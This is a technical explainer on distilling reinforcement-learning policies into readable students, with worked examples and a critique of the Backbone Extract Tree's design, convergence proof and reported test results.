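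The bound is much better for a student that rarely errs in the states it reaches itself. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in those states, then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If a slip costs at most five units before the teacher recovers, the extra cost is at most $5 \times 200 \times 0.01 = 10$. If a single slip can ruin the whole run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to 400. The damage from imperfect copying therefore depends heavily on how forgiving the task is.

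### Correcting the student with DAgger and VIPER

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the student on the states it reaches itself. The designer

1. runs the teacher, records its states and actions, and fits a first student;
2. runs that student and records the states it reaches;
3. asks the teacher which action it would have taken in each of those states;
4. adds the answers to all the earlier data and fits a new student;
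5. repeats steps 2 to 4, and keeps the student that does best in a final test.

After the late turn at the doorway, the next round of data includes the corner behind the door, labelled with the actions the teacher would take to get out. This requires an environment where the student can make mistakes safely and a teacher that can supply an action for any state, so a log of old runs is not enough. The teacher's actions may also be poor in a corner it never encountered in training.

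Ross and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, at least one of the students comes close to the $uT\varepsilon$ bound, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest average error that any single student of the chosen type could reach on the states collected over all the rounds. If no small tree can reproduce the teacher's choices, $\varepsilon$ stays high however many rounds are run. The proof also requires the student's training loss to be strongly convex (roughly, to have a single bowl-shaped minimum), a condition that decision trees do not meet.

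DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between student and teacher. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) constructs a task in which this leads DAgger to choose the worse of two students. The chosen student agrees with the teacher in nearly every state it visits but earns nothing, because it makes a mistake at the one point that matters. The rejected student earns almost the full return despite disagreeing with the teacher in most of the states it visits.

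Their method, VIPER, follows DAgger's rounds but resamples the data before fitting each tree. It draws each state with a probability proportional to the gap between the teacher's best and worst action values. Suppose the record has 980 ordinary states with a gap of 0.5 and 20 low-battery states with a gap of 32. The low-battery states make up 2% of the record, but

$$\frac{20 \times 32}{20 \times 32 + 980 \times 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

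of the resampled data. A standard tree-fitting algorithm then works much harder to get them right.

If the teacher has no action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the teacher's action probabilities. The weights then measure how confidently the teacher rejects its least likely action. As with Huang and colleagues' critical states, this is only a proxy for how much the choice of action matters.

VIPER produced trees of under 1,000 nodes that played perfectly on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, a simplified Pong, and Atari Pong with object positions in place of pixels. The trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. Few people could read a tree with hundreds of nodes, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted to prove properties of the policy, and a computer can check every branch. In the simplified Pong, the check found a starting position from which the tree lost, and making the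 paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that VIPER has no performance guarantee for trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees also do not reach the best trade-off between size and performance.

A more basic problem is that the best small policy may use a strategy quite unlike the teacher's. In Akrour and colleagues' example, a simple controller might do better to crawl where a complex one would run, and copying fragments of a run won't teach it to crawl. *SPOT* (2025) likewise argues for optimising a small tree directly for return, because even a student with a perfect teacher will struggle if the teacher's policy doesn't fit into the tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also warns that VIPER's trees perform poorly when they approximate the teacher badly.

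### Do readable policies have to perform worse?

Hu and colleagues' scheduling programs are a counterexample to the strong version of the claim, since they beat a network that had the same choices. But readability did reduce performance compared with the strongest method, a neural scheduler that samples and improves complete schedules. It had a smaller excess than the programs on 12 of the 16 groups, though the programs won on four of the groups with the most jobs. The neural scheduler could also place individual operations, while the programs could only pick among five existing rules.

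Imitation from images at first appears to work even better. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) ran trained networks for 1,000 episodes and fitted decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression to the recorded choices. For Atari games, an encoder first compressed the images to 16 numbers. The trees almost exactly matched the return of their DQN and PPO teachers in Ms. Pac-Man and reached 99% and 103% of it in Road Runner, even though the method has no DAgger-style rounds to limit compounding errors.

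These trees are hard to read, however. Qian and colleagues drew them only to a depth of three but measured the return of the full trees. The 16 numbers also have no known meaning, so a reader can follow the test "feature 13 is at most 0.81" without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The results show that a tree can replace the last stage of the network without much loss, but they don't show how much return would be lost by using a policy that a person can understand.

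The same experiment included a simulated moon landing, where the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. Here the results varied far more:

| Teacher in the moon landing | Tree's return, % of teacher's | Logistic regression's return, % of teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 |
| A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 |
| DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 |

The tree copied from DQN agreed with its teacher in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%, but the logistic regression earned over four times as much reward. Choosing a replacement controller by fidelity alone would therefore have meant picking the tree, which performed worse. Linear regression failed with all three teachers, and its errors accumulated until the lander crashed. It predicts an action's number and rounds it, which makes sense only if action 2 lies between actions 1 and 3. Given the worst-case bounds, we would expect this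 contrast between tasks if a wrong move does less harm in Ms. Pac-Man than in a landing.

The best evidence that self-interpretable models perform worse than neural networks comes from continuous control, where Akrour and colleagues' smallest policies did worse on all seven tasks. Trees and rules hold an action fixed across a region of states, so they need many regions to approximate a smooth change in force. Akrour and colleagues' blending avoids this, but with ten examples, the policy still uses the default action in large parts of the state space.

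Theory does not guarantee that a policy small enough to read will perform well. Hu and colleagues prove that, if similar states have similar values, the best program's shortfall in value shrinks exponentially with its depth $d$, in proportion to $c^d/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $c$, which is below 1, is the largest fraction of a region that can remain after a split. If each condition halves the region, $c^d$ is 1/16 at a depth of four, which Hu and colleagues chose for readability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies this by 100. The bound therefore permits a large loss at that depth, although it shows that adding depth eventually removes the loss.

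The claim is therefore wrong in general. A readable policy can match or beat a network when the inputs are already meaningful and a short list of conditions is enough for the task. It tends to perform worse when the actions are continuous or the model must be very small. Many of the favourable results also depend on a designer's earlier work, such as supplying object positions for Pong or five proven rules for the factory.

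### Which procedure to use

| Procedure | What it needs | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | An environment with rewards | Many runs, often for each candidate structure | The search settles on a weak policy, or the size limit rules out a good one |
| Plain imitation | A log of the teacher's states and actions | One round of fitting | The student drifts into states missing from the log |
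| DAgger | An environment, and a teacher that can label any state | New runs, labels and fitting in every round | The student grows large and may still fail in the few states that matter |
| VIPER | The same, with the teacher's action values or probabilities | The same | Wrong action values put the emphasis on the wrong states |

If the network will stay in control, the interpretable model has to be a student that imitates it as the teacher. When only a log of the teacher's behaviour is available, as Liu and colleagues assume for the Backbone Extract Tree, plain imitation is the only choice. The student can then describe the teacher's behaviour in the states the teacher visited, but its fidelity there doesn't justify putting it in control. When a simulator and access to the teacher are available, DAgger is the better starting point.

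VIPER suits a designer who cares most about decisions where mistakes are most serious and has reason to trust the teacher's action values. But its resampling changes how often each kind of state appears. In the vacuum cleaner's resampled data, low-battery states make up 57% of the examples, so they would look like the robot's normal condition. To describe typical behaviour, the designer should run the teacher's original, unweighted record through the finished tree and count how many states reach each leaf.

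If the readable policy will replace the network, direct training is worth trying first when the inputs have clear meanings and simulated runs take little compute. When random exploration rarely finds any reward, copying a trained teacher can be a much easier way to start. If the student has high fidelity but a low return, VIPER's weighting may correct the few decisions that cause the low return. If fidelity stays low after several rounds with more data, the structure is probably too small for the teacher's strategy. The designer can then allow a larger model or train the small one directly so that it can learn a different strategy.

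## Building a tree of representative states

Liu and colleagues designed the Backbone Extract Tree (BET) around their hypothesis that consistent decisions are less prone to error. They call a region inert if the agent always takes the same action there, and sensitive if it is prone to error. Sensitive regions are hard to describe directly, so BET describes the inert ones using representative states called *Bones* and measures a state's distance from them.

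### How the program builds the tree

Suppose a delivery robot has two actions, to keep its speed or to brake, and its state consists of its distance to the nearest obstacle and its speed. To build the top node of the tree, the program

1. runs the teacher for many episodes and pools the recorded state–action pairs, ignoring their order;
2. splits the pool by action, so that all the "keep" states form one group and all the "brake" states another;
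3. divides each group into $N$ clusters of similar states and stores the average state of each cluster as a Bone.

If $T_{c,j}$ is cluster $j$ of the states in which the teacher took action $c$, its Bone is

$$B_{c,j} = \frac{1}{|T_{c,j}|}\sum_{s\in T_{c,j}} s.$$

The clustering is essentially *k-means*, the most common clustering method. It starts from a guess at the centres, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

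The node has one branch for each action. The program sends a state down the branch whose Bones are nearest on average:

$$\text{branch}(s) = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d(s,B_{c,j}),$$

where $d$ is a distance between states and $\arg\min_c$ picks the action for which the expression is smallest.

Some recorded states end up in the wrong branch. The brake branch, for example, may receive a few states in which the teacher kept its speed. The program therefore treats the states in each branch as a new pool, splits it by action, finds new Bones and routes the states again. Each new node has one branch for each different action among its states. A branch whose states all share one action needs no further splitting.

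Every branch therefore has a meaning, such as "this state resembles those in which the robot brakes", whereas the questions in an ordinary decision tree may have none. This is why Liu and colleagues expect BET to stay readable at greater depth. But the meaning of a branch depends on the branches above it. A state on the path brake–keep looked like a brake state relative to all the records, but like a keep state relative to those that also took the brake branch. After four or five branches, few readers could put the meaning into words.

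Liu and colleagues take part of their description of BET from an earlier paper on decision trees. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree in which each inner node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability of going right. Each leaf holds a distribution over the possible answers that, after training, is the same for every input. Frosst and Hinton call the leaf a "bigot" for this reason, and Liu and colleagues use the same word for BET's branches.

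The two trees learn differently, however. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights in Frosst and Hinton's tree at once to bring its predictions closer to the targets. BET has no such weights, and its Bones are plain averages. Frosst and Hinton's tree could also learn from the teacher's probabilities. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it reached 94.5% accuracy when it learned from the correct labels alone and 96.8% when the targets also included the teacher's predictions. BET can't do this because it receives only the action the teacher chose.

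### From distances to probabilities

BET also estimates a probability for each action. It first converts each distance into a similarity with a *Gaussian kernel*, a bell-shaped function that is 1 at the Bone and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s,B) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(s,B)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The *kernel width* $\sigma$ sets how far a Bone's influence reaches. At a distance of $\sigma$ the similarity is 0.61, and at $3\sigma$ it is 0.01. BET then adds up the similarities to each action's Bones and applies a *softmax*, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

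$$P(a=i\mid s) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\sum_{j} \mathrm{sim}(s,B_{i,j})\bigr)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp\bigl(\sum_{j} \mathrm{sim}(s,B_{k,j})\bigr)},$$

where $M$ is the number of actions in the node. Liu and colleagues then divide these values by their sum, which changes nothing because they already add up to 1.

The program repeats the calculation at each node on the way down. The paper has no formula for combining the results from different levels, so the simplest choice is to use the probabilities from the last node. It also has no separate formula for the risk score. Two natural candidates are the distance to the nearest Bone, which follows the stated hypothesis, and one minus the highest action probability. In a plot of a two-dimensional toy data set, Liu and colleagues found the error-prone areas near the decision boundaries, where a score based on probabilities would also place them.

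### The delivery robot, worked through

Put the robot's distance to the obstacle and its speed on scales from 0 to 1. Suppose that clustering has produced two Bones for each action:

- keep: (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.5), which are states with plenty of room and moderate speed;
- brake: (0.2, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9), which are states close to an obstacle at higher speed.

The kernel width is 0.2, so $2\sigma^2 = 0.08$, and $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance.

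Take the state (0.8, 0.4), which lies exactly halfway between the two keep Bones. Its squared distance to each is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, so each similarity is $\exp(-0.02/0.08) = 0.78$ and the keep total is 1.56. The squared distances to the brake Bones are 0.40 and 0.50, which give similarities of 0.007 and 0.002. The probability of keep is then

$$\frac{e^{1.558}}{e^{1.558}+e^{0.009}} \approx 0.82.$$

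The same calculation for two other states gives the results below.

| State | Mean distance to keep Bones | Mean distance to brake Bones | Similarity total, keep | Similarity total, brake | P(keep) | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.14 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 0.01 | 0.82 | keep |
| (0.50, 0.58) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.53 | brake |
| (0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.50 | brake |

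At (0.50, 0.58) the robot is at a middling distance and speed, and BET's two formulas favour different actions. Keep is slightly more probable, because the state is close to the keep Bone at (0.7, 0.5) and the kernel gives most weight to close Bones. But the other keep Bone is far away, which raises keep's mean distance enough for the program to send the state down the brake branch.

A lower node can correct the route. Suppose the brake branch received all the brake states and a few stray keep states, and the program found Bones for those keep states at (0.45, 0.55) and (0.5, 0.7). The state (0.50, 0.58) has a mean distance of 0.09 to these Bones and 0.34 to the brake Bones, so the program now sends it to keep with a probability of 0.79. This state looks fairly safe here, although it looked almost as doubtful as possible one level up, at the top of the tree. A risk score therefore means little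 unless the designer specifies which node it comes from.

At (0, 0) the robot has stopped against the obstacle. The nearest Bone is 0.63 away, more than three kernel widths, so all similarities are close to zero and the softmax divides the probability almost equally.

### One score for two problems

The probabilities alone do not distinguish the ambiguous state (0.50, 0.58) from the unfamiliar state (0, 0), though the developer would need to handle them differently. For the ambiguous state, collecting more records from the middle region would help locate where the teacher starts to brake. For the unfamiliar state, the developer would first have to find out whether the teacher behaves sensibly there.

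*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) described this problem before BET. It occurs in DUQ, an image classifier that uses a similar kernel to measure how far an image is from the centre of each class. An ambiguous image lies between two centres, but the kernel falls off so quickly that the image seems far from both. The image then gets about the same score as one unlike anything in the training data.

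They recommend two separate scores, the entropy of the class probabilities and the density of the training data around the image, measured on the network's internal features. They tested both scores on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and on pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, which density could not do, but only density reliably separated clothing from digits.

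Separate scores also helped on photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained classifiers on small pictures of animals and vehicles and tested how well each score picked out photographs of house numbers. Density scored 97.9 and DUQ's kernel distance 93.7, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. These classifiers are not agents, but the same geometry causes the confusion in BET.

A designer can separate the two quantities in BET by using the similarity totals without the softmax. The sum over all actions shows how familiar the state is, and each action's share of that sum shows how clearly the state belongs to that action. For the three states, the sums are 1.57, 1.10 and 0.007, and the shares for keep are 99%, 55% and 2%. The state (0, 0) now has a 98% share for brake, but its sum is almost zero, so the high share doesn't indicate certainty. In Akrour and colleagues' blend of stored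 examples, a small total share for the examples is a similar warning.

Reporting only the distance to the nearest Bone would not be safe either. The program clusters the keep states separately from the brake states, so both actions can have a Bone in the same place. In a region where the teacher keeps its speed half the time and brakes the other half, a state can lie exactly on a Bone and still have a probability of 0.5. Closeness to a Bone is evidence of uniform decisions only if the Bones of all the other actions are far away.

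### Limits built into the formulas

The state (0.8, 0.4) is about as clear a case of keep as this tree can represent, yet its probability is only 0.82. Each similarity is at most 1, so an action's total is at most $N$. The highest possible probability in a node with $M$ actions is therefore

$$P_{\max} = \frac{e^{N}}{e^{N}+M-1}.$$

With two Bones per action and two actions, the limit is $7.39/8.39 = 0.88$. An action reaches it only if both its Bones lie exactly on the state, and no state in the robot's tree gets more than 0.83 for keep. A value of 0.82 therefore does not mean that the student disagrees with the teacher 18% of the time in such states.

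The limit also depends on the number of actions left in the node. With two Bones each, it is 0.71 for four actions and 0.88 for two, so a state can look safer further down the tree simply because fewer actions remain. Using each action's share of the total similarity removes this limit.

Routing by mean distance causes a more serious problem, because it works against actions whose Bones lie far apart. Suppose the robot keeps its speed in two situations, with Bones at (0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5), and brakes in between, with Bones at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6). The state (0.1, 0.6) is 0.1 away from one keep Bone and at least 0.4 from either brake Bone. But the other keep Bone is 0.81 away, so the mean distance is 0.45 for keep and 0.42 for brake, and the rule assigns the state to brake. The softmax, with the same kernel width as before, still favours keep, with a probability of 0.66.

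With squared distances, the result is worse. The mean squared distance to a set of Bones equals the squared distance to their average plus a constant for how spread out they are:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \lVert s-B_{c,j}\rVert^2 = \lVert s-\bar B_c\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \lVert B_{c,j}-\bar B_c\rVert^2.$$

Here $\bar B_c$ is the average of the action's Bones. The boundary between two actions is then a straight line (a flat surface when there are more features), however many Bones each action has. In the example, both actions have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), and the constants are 0.16 for keep and 0.01 for brake. Every state is therefore assigned to brake, including those exactly on a keep Bone. This defeats Liu and colleagues' purpose in storing several Bones, which is to let a node represent regions with complicated shapes.

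The usual method, described in Christensen's lecture slides *Prototypes & NN*, avoids the problem. It runs k-means on each class separately, labels the resulting centres, and gives a new case the label of its single nearest centre. These steps are almost the same as those of a BET node. This rule would assign (0.1, 0.6) and (0.50, 0.58) to keep, as the softmax does. Christensen warns that the boundaries may be poor, because k-means places each class's centres without regard to the other classes. BET's lower nodes are a way to repair such boundaries, but they would have less to repair if the top node used a better rule.

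### Does the training settle?

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that BET's training converges. Their cost is

$$J = \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}\sum_{c}\log D_{\ell,c},$$

where $P^{\ell}$ is the probability of reaching node $\ell$, and $D_{\ell,c}$ is the total distance from that node's states with action $c$ to their Bones. They describe this as minimising a cross-entropy, which would compare predicted probabilities with the teacher's actions. But $J$ contains no predictions, only distances within each action's group. A falling $J$ would show that the Bones fit their clusters more tightly, not that the student imitates the teacher better.

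Liu and colleagues claim to prove that the cost $J$ never rises from one round to the next and cannot fall below zero. For the first claim, they define the change as $J_t - J_{t-1}$, but on the next line they calculate the ratio of the new cost to the old. Because the ratio is positive, they conclude that the difference is zero or negative. But if the cost rose from 4 to 5, the ratio would be 1.25, which is also positive.

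They also write that the old Bones give a smaller cost than the new ones, which would mean that the cost goes up. They probably meant the reverse, which is true for squared distances within one cluster because the average of the cluster's states minimizes the total squared distance to them. But this fixes the argument only for a single node. When the Bones at the top move, some states change branches, and the costs of the nodes below can rise.

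The second claim is false because of the logarithm, which is negative whenever the total distance is below 1. If five states each lie 0.1 metres from their Bone, the total is 0.5 and $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. In centimetres, the total is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9, so the sign of the cost depends on the units. The logarithm falls without limit as the total approaches zero, and it is undefined if every state coincides with its Bone.

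Liu and colleagues conclude from these two claims that the optimisation "depicts a convex function". A convex function is bowl-shaped, so any minimum is the lowest point overall. But a cost can fall steadily towards a lower bound without being convex, and the clustering cost is not convex.

The sum of squared distances from points to their nearest centres is not a convex function of the centres. Five points on a line, at −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5, show this. With two clusters, the best centres are −3 and 1.33, which give a sum of 5.17. Swapping the two centres gives the same sum. If the function were convex, its value halfway between these two solutions would be at most 5.17. But halfway, both centres are at −0.83, and the sum is 28.6.

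Ordinary k-means has a weaker guarantee. Schubert (2022) explains in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that neither assigning points to their nearest centre nor moving the centres to the averages can increase the sum of squared distances. There are only finitely many ways to divide the points into clusters, so the program must eventually stop if it keeps a point in its current cluster when another centre is equally close.

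K-means may still stop at poor clusters. Finding the best clusters is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large data set. Li, Metel and Takeda (2025), in *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees*, use the same five points to show that k-means does not always reach even a local optimum, where no small change is an improvement, although many researchers have believed that it does. If the starting centres are 0 and 2.5, k-means stops with the clusters {−4, −2, 0} and {1.5, 2.5}, whose centres are −2 and 2. The point 0 is equally far from both centres, so it stays in its cluster, and the sum of squares is 8.5. Moving it to the other cluster would lower the sum to 5.17.

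For BET, the two outcomes would be different sets of representative states from the same records. A developer who describes an agent's habits from its Bones should therefore run the clustering from several starting points and check that the resulting Bones are similar. Li and colleagues also propose a modified algorithm that checks whether moving a single point would reduce the loss when k-means stops, and continues if so. In their experiments, this lowered the clustering loss without increasing the order of computing time per round.

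Construction of the whole tree is also guaranteed to finish if the program completes the clustering at each node before starting on the nodes below it, and the designer sets a maximum depth. Without a maximum depth, the program might never finish. In the example where squared distances send every state to brake, the next node receives the same records as the one above. If it starts from the same centres, it finds the same Bones, and the split repeats forever.

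Because of these flaws, the evidence for BET has to come from its performance, not from the proof. The flaws don't show that BET imitates badly, and Liu and colleagues report high fidelity in their tests.

### Choosing the settings

The BET paper does not report the number of Bones, the kernel width, the tree depth or the feature scaling, and it leaves the choice of distance function open. Its code link is only a placeholder, so anyone who rebuilds BET has to choose these settings, and each can change both the actions and the reported risk.

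One Bone per action is the easiest to read. But Carnegie Mellon University's *lecture 15* explains that using a single representative per class implicitly assumes each class fills one compact, convex region. A robot that brakes both for walls at high speed and for people at low speed would need at least two Bones for braking.

A popular way to choose the number is to plot the sum of squared distances against the number of clusters and look for a bend, or "elbow". Schubert shows that such plots look much the same even for data without clusters, and that the apparent bend depends on how the axes are drawn. He recommends alternatives such as the *variance ratio criterion*:

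$$\mathrm{VRC}_k = \frac{(\mathrm{SSE}_1-\mathrm{SSE}_k)/(k-1)}{\mathrm{SSE}_k/(n-k)}.$$

$\mathrm{SSE}_k$ is the sum of squared distances with $k$ clusters, and $n$ is the number of data points. A high value of the criterion means the clusters lie far apart relative to the scatter within them. On artificial data with 25 clusters, the criterion correctly picked 25, while every elbow-based rule Schubert tried failed. On evenly spread data with no clusters, it picked 9 or 20, depending on the largest number he allowed. It can't assess $k=1$, because the formula would divide by zero.

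In BET, the number of Bones also affects the probabilities. With two actions, the highest possible probability rises from 0.73 with one Bone each to 0.99 with five each. An action with more Bones than another can reach a larger similarity total, which favours it regardless of what the teacher does. But it is difficult to give every action the same number of Bones when some actions are rare. An emergency stop that occurs three times in the log can't have five clusters, and a Bone that represents three states counts as much as one that represents 10,000.

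**Kernel width.** The robot's Bones give quite different probabilities of keep when only the kernel width changes:

| Kernel width | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.50, 0.58) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

A narrow kernel makes even clear states look doubtful, because they are some distance from the nearest Bone. A wide kernel lets distant Bones affect every decision, and at a width of 0.5 the preferred action at (0.50, 0.58) changes from keep to brake. The designer can reasonably set aside some of the teacher's runs and choose the width that gives the highest probabilities to the actions the teacher took in them. Setting aside whole runs is better than setting aside individual states, because neighbouring states within a run are nearly identical and splitting them up would make the test too easy.

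Features should be scaled before clustering. If the vacuum cleaner records its charge from 0 to 100 and the presence of dirt as 0 or 1, a difference of one percentage point in charge counts as much as the difference between a clean floor and a dirty one. The clusters will then depend almost entirely on charge. Schubert lists unequal scales as one reason k-means can work badly, and lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2010) include an instruction to centre and scale the data before using any method of this kind.

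The usual correction subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, but this gives irrelevant features as much weight as important ones. If the state includes the colour of the carpet, two otherwise identical situations may end up far apart. A designer who knows which features matter to the task can weight them accordingly, but then the risk score partly reflects the designer's opinion of what the agent should attend to.

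**Distance function.** Squared straight-line distance suits k-means because the average of a cluster minimises the total squared distance to its states. Li and colleagues extend this result to Bregman divergences, a wider family of measures. The average does not generally minimise the total plain distance, as Schubert points out. For three states at 0, 0 and 9 on a line, the distances to the average, 3, add up to 12, while the distances to 0 add up to only 9. If the designer wants to use plain distance throughout, *k-medoids* is a better choice, because it uses a recorded state as each cluster's centre and minimises the total distance to it.

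A recorded centre is also easier to interpret, because an average of real states may be impossible. If the vacuum cleaner drives forward on both sides of a chair, the average of those positions may be inside the chair. Averaging directions causes a similar problem. Headings of 359° and 1° are both almost due north, but their average is 180°, which is due south. The designer can store the sine and cosine of the angle instead, or show the reader the recorded state nearest to each Bone.

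Adding levels to the tree can correct routing errors, but each lower node has fewer records to learn from. Frosst and Hinton note that a typical node low in a decision tree uses only a very small fraction of the training data, so it tends to overfit. In BET, a lower node may place two Bones among six stray states and then give a confident decision near them. The designer can require a minimum number of records in each node and add a level only if it improves fidelity on held-out runs.

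## What the tests of the Backbone Extract Tree show

In January 2024, Liu and colleagues reported tests in which BET played five games in place of the trained agents it had copied. In Predator-Prey, a predator chases its prey. In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. Lunar Lander is the simulated moon landing. The other two games are small StarCraft II battles. In 3m, each side has three marines. In 2s_vs_1sc, two mobile units called Stalkers face a Spine Crawler, a stronger defensive structure.

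The teacher was a DQN in Flappy Bird and Lunar Lander. In StarCraft II, it was trained with QMIX, a method for training teams. According to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), QMIX gives each unit its own network for estimating action values and combines the units' values into one team value during training. The team's value can't fall when one unit's value rises, so each unit can choose its own highest-valued action during a game.

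### Scores in the five games

Liu and colleagues compared BET with seven other students. ID3 and CART are standard decision trees. KNN (k-nearest neighbours) picks the most common action among the recorded states most similar to the current one. GBDT adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The other three were DAgger, VIPER and BOCMER, an earlier method by the same first author. Each score is an average over 200 games.

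| Player | Predator-Prey | Flappy Bird | Lunar Lander | 3m, games won | 2s_vs_1sc, games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −70.23 | 24.79 | 283.33 | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| ID3 | −72.81 | −5.00 | −353.77 | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| CART | −72.98 | −4.93 | −309.73 | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| KNN | −70.89 | 14.09 | −190.79 | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| GBDT | −71.08 | 7.98 | 223.30 | 79.7% | 82.9% |
| DAgger | −70.07 | 18.09 | 25.56 | 75.7% | 79.3% |
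| VIPER | −70.95 | 14.33 | −71.47 | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| BOCMER | −68.56 | 24.77 | 269.22 | 81.5% | 83.2% |
| BET | −70.30 | 24.46 | 282.63 | 88.2% | 94.0% |

BET scored highest of the student models in Lunar Lander, where it earned 99.8% of its teacher's return, and in both battles. BOCMER did better in Flappy Bird and Predator-Prey, and DAgger also beat BET in Predator-Prey. Liu and colleagues suggest that simple games don't require a model of the error-prone areas. But the methods differ little in Predator-Prey, where every score lies between −73 and −68. Liu and colleagues also write that all the methods work well in these two simple games, although ID3 and CART scored about −5 in Flappy Bird, compared with the teacher's 24.79.

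The table doesn't show how much the scores vary, but the uncertainty in the battle results can be roughly estimated if each win rate comes from 200 games. In the Stalker battle, BET's shortfall against its teacher is 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% range of about −3 to 6, so it may be no worse than its teacher there. In the marine battle, the shortfall is 6 points, with a range of about 0.5 to 11.5, so BET is probably worse than its teacher. BET's 10-point lead over VIPER in the Stalker battle is too large to be luck in the test games, but luck could just explain its 6.7-point lead over BOCMER in the marine battle. These estimates don't include variation between trained students.

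The paper doesn't report how large the trees are, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. A BET with a Bone for nearly every recorded state could copy the record almost perfectly but would be too large to read. The Lunar Lander score therefore shows that some BET can replace the teacher there, but not that a readable one can.

The ordinary trees also did surprisingly badly in Lunar Lander. Qian and colleagues' tree kept nearly half of its DQN teacher's return there, while CART scored −309.73. A shallower tree or a smaller record could explain the difference, but Liu and colleagues don't report the tree depth or record size for their baselines.

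### BOCMER and a puzzle in the comparison

BOCMER also explains a decision by pointing to a stored state, but it stores states at the edge of a region, whereas BET's Bones lie in the middle of a cluster. *Keeping Minimal Experience to Achieve Efficient Interpretable Policy Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) described the method as BCMER. The journal version is *Effective Interpretable Policy Distillation via Critical Experience Point Identification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

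For each recorded state $e$, the program

1. finds the nearest recorded state $e'$ in which the teacher took a different action;
2. looks for other states that share $e$'s action and lie closer to $e'$ than $e$ does;
3. keeps $e$ if there are none, and discards it otherwise.

Suppose the delivery robot's record contains only its distance to an obstacle. It braked at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and kept its speed at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The nearest state to 0.1 with a different action is 0.5. The braking states 0.2 and 0.3 are both closer to 0.5 than 0.1 is, so the program discards 0.1. In the end it keeps only 0.3 and 0.5.

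To choose an action, BOCMER finds the nearest stored state and repeats the action the teacher took there. In this example, it switches at 0.4, halfway between the two stored states, from braking to keeping speed. BET with one Bone per action would store the averages, 0.2 and 0.7, and switch at 0.45. A reader can use BOCMER's examples to see where the agent's choice changes and BET's to see what a typical case looks like.

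Discarding states saves a lot of space because a trained agent visits similar states repeatedly. In Predator-Prey, the predator is very close to its prey in most of the recorded states. Liu and colleagues found that the method kept between 1.4% and 19.1% of the 10,000 states recorded in each of four simple games. That still leaves 140 to 1,910 examples per game, which is too many to read through, although each decision depends on only one.

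They argue that the discarded states cannot affect a nearest-neighbour model, in which case BOCMER should act exactly like one that keeps the whole record. In practice, they found almost no loss of reward in three games and some loss in Flappy Bird. Yet in the BET paper's table, BOCMER scored 269.22 in Lunar Lander, while KNN, which also relies on the nearest states, scored −190.79.

Discarding states is unlikely to have added 460 points. More likely, the two methods learned from different records, scaled the features differently, or used different numbers of neighbours. If so, the table does not compare the methods under the same conditions, and BET's lead over the simpler models may have similar causes. Running all the methods on one record could check this, but BET appears to have no released code, and the paper that Liu and colleagues posted in January 2024 appears to have no later version.

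### How hard are these battles?

Liu and colleagues describe their two StarCraft II battles as "super hard". Both use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate learned policy controls each unit. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues sorted the 14 standard battles into Easy, Hard and Super-Hard by how well existing learning methods did.

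Samvelyan and colleagues class the Stalker battle as Easy, and they regard the Easy battles as sanity checks for new methods. Four methods won between 98% and 100% of its games. QMIX won all of them, but it won only 1% and 3% of games in two of the Super-Hard battles. The QMIX agent that BET copied won 95.3% of its games in the Stalker battle, so it was a little weaker than Samvelyan and colleagues' QMIX agent.

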